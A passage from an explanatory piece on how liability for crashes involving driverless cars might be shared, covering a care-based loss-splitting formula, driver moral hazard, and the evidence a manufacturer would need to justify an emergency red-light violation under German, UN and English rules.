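*s<sub>i</sub>* = (σ<sub>*i*</sub>/*c<sub>i</sub>*) / (σ<sub>*i*</sub>/*c<sub>i</sub>* + σ<sub>*j*</sub>/*c<sub>j</sub>*)

Here *c* is the care a party took and σ is the standard for that party. If both standards are 1, the driverless car's care is 3, and the human's care is 1, the human pays 75 percent. Raising the driverless car's standard to 3 makes the split equal. Di and colleagues designed the formula to work even when both parties exceed their standards, because under an earlier formula the more careful party could then pay the larger share.

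Their main finding is that human drivers may become less careful when driverless cars make the roads safer, which economists call moral hazard. A simple example shows how. Suppose the chance of a crash is inversely proportional to the two care levels multiplied together, and each unit of care costs the driver the same amount. If the costs are such that the driver chooses a care level of 1 when the driverless car's is also 1, the formula gives these results:

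| Driverless car's care | Standard for driverless car | Human driver's care | Crash risk | Manufacturer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.66 | 51% | 18% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.62 | 54% | 38% |

Tripling the driverless car's care would cut the risk to 33 percent if the human drove as before, but the human relaxes, so the risk falls only to 51 percent. A stricter standard for the driverless car doubles the manufacturer's share, which gives the manufacturer a reason to improve the car further, but it also lowers the human's share and makes the human slightly less careful. The lawmaker has to balance these effects.

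Di and colleagues' model doesn't include traffic rules, so applying it to emergency violations requires an assumption about how courts would treat them. If courts treated every violation as careless, a car that broke a rule and still crashed would bear a larger share of the loss. Its manufacturer would then have a reason to stop allowing emergency violations, even if they prevented more crashes than they caused. In the model, every crash also has the same average loss, so the manufacturer gains nothing by making a crash less severe. A court that wanted cars to run a red light to halve the speed of an impact would have to reward that explicitly.

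### What a manufacturer would have to prove

The doctrines for human drivers and the conditions in the exceptional-driving principles suggest what a court would want to know about an emergency violation, but no statute described here contains a full checklist for defending one. Each point the court would consider needs its own record.

| Point to prove | Record needed |
|---|---|
| A serious collision was likely | Sensor data, predicted paths and the estimated chance of a crash |
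| No lawful action would have avoided it | The alternatives the planner considered and their predicted results |
| The violation didn't endanger someone new | Other road users' positions, the clearances and any hidden areas |
| The car hadn't created the danger | Its speed and following distance in the preceding seconds |
| The violation ended when the danger did | Its path until it was obeying the rules again |
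| The software worked as approved | The software version and all its settings |

German law already requires some of this. The keeper must store the vehicle's position, speed and acceleration, the software version, and which safety system acted, including after near-accidents. The version of the law sent to Germany's upper house also requires manufacturers to equip vehicles so that keepers can store this data (Bundesrat, 2021). UN Regulation 157 requires a record of when each emergency manoeuvre began and ended. These records can show that a car swerved at a certain speed, but the German list doesn't include the options that the planner rejected, which are the best evidence that it had no lawful alternative.

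The manufacturer could fill this gap by saving the planner's inputs and rerunning the same software on them afterwards. An independent expert could then remove the truck from the inputs and check whether the car still runs the light. If it does, the truck wasn't the reason. The test is especially useful for a planner that adds up penalties, because its ordinary log may contain only the total.

The truck at the red light shows how difficult the proof could be. To escape, the car has to start moving when the truck is 45 metres away and travelling at 15 metres per second. The truck driver could still stop by braking quite gently, at 2.5 metres per second squared. A second later, the car can no longer escape, but the driver could still stop by braking at 3.75 metres per second squared, well within a truck's ability on a dry road. The driver could therefore tell the court, perhaps truthfully,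 that they were about to brake.

The manufacturer would have to show that the prediction of a crash was reasonable at the time, since it couldn't prove that the crash was certain. It could show, for example, that very few drivers who approach a red light at that speed and distance without slowing go on to stop. A reasonable belief that turns out to be wrong can also satisfy the test for duress of circumstances. In England, a driver who relies on section 34(4) must prove the emergency, whereas prosecutors must disprove duress of circumstances once the defence has produced some evidence of it.

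A regulator would also need evidence about the whole fleet. If a trigger's false alarms far outnumber real emergencies, as with the one described earlier, the manufacturer might win every court case where breaking the rule was justified and still lose its authorisation because of the violations that false alarms caused.
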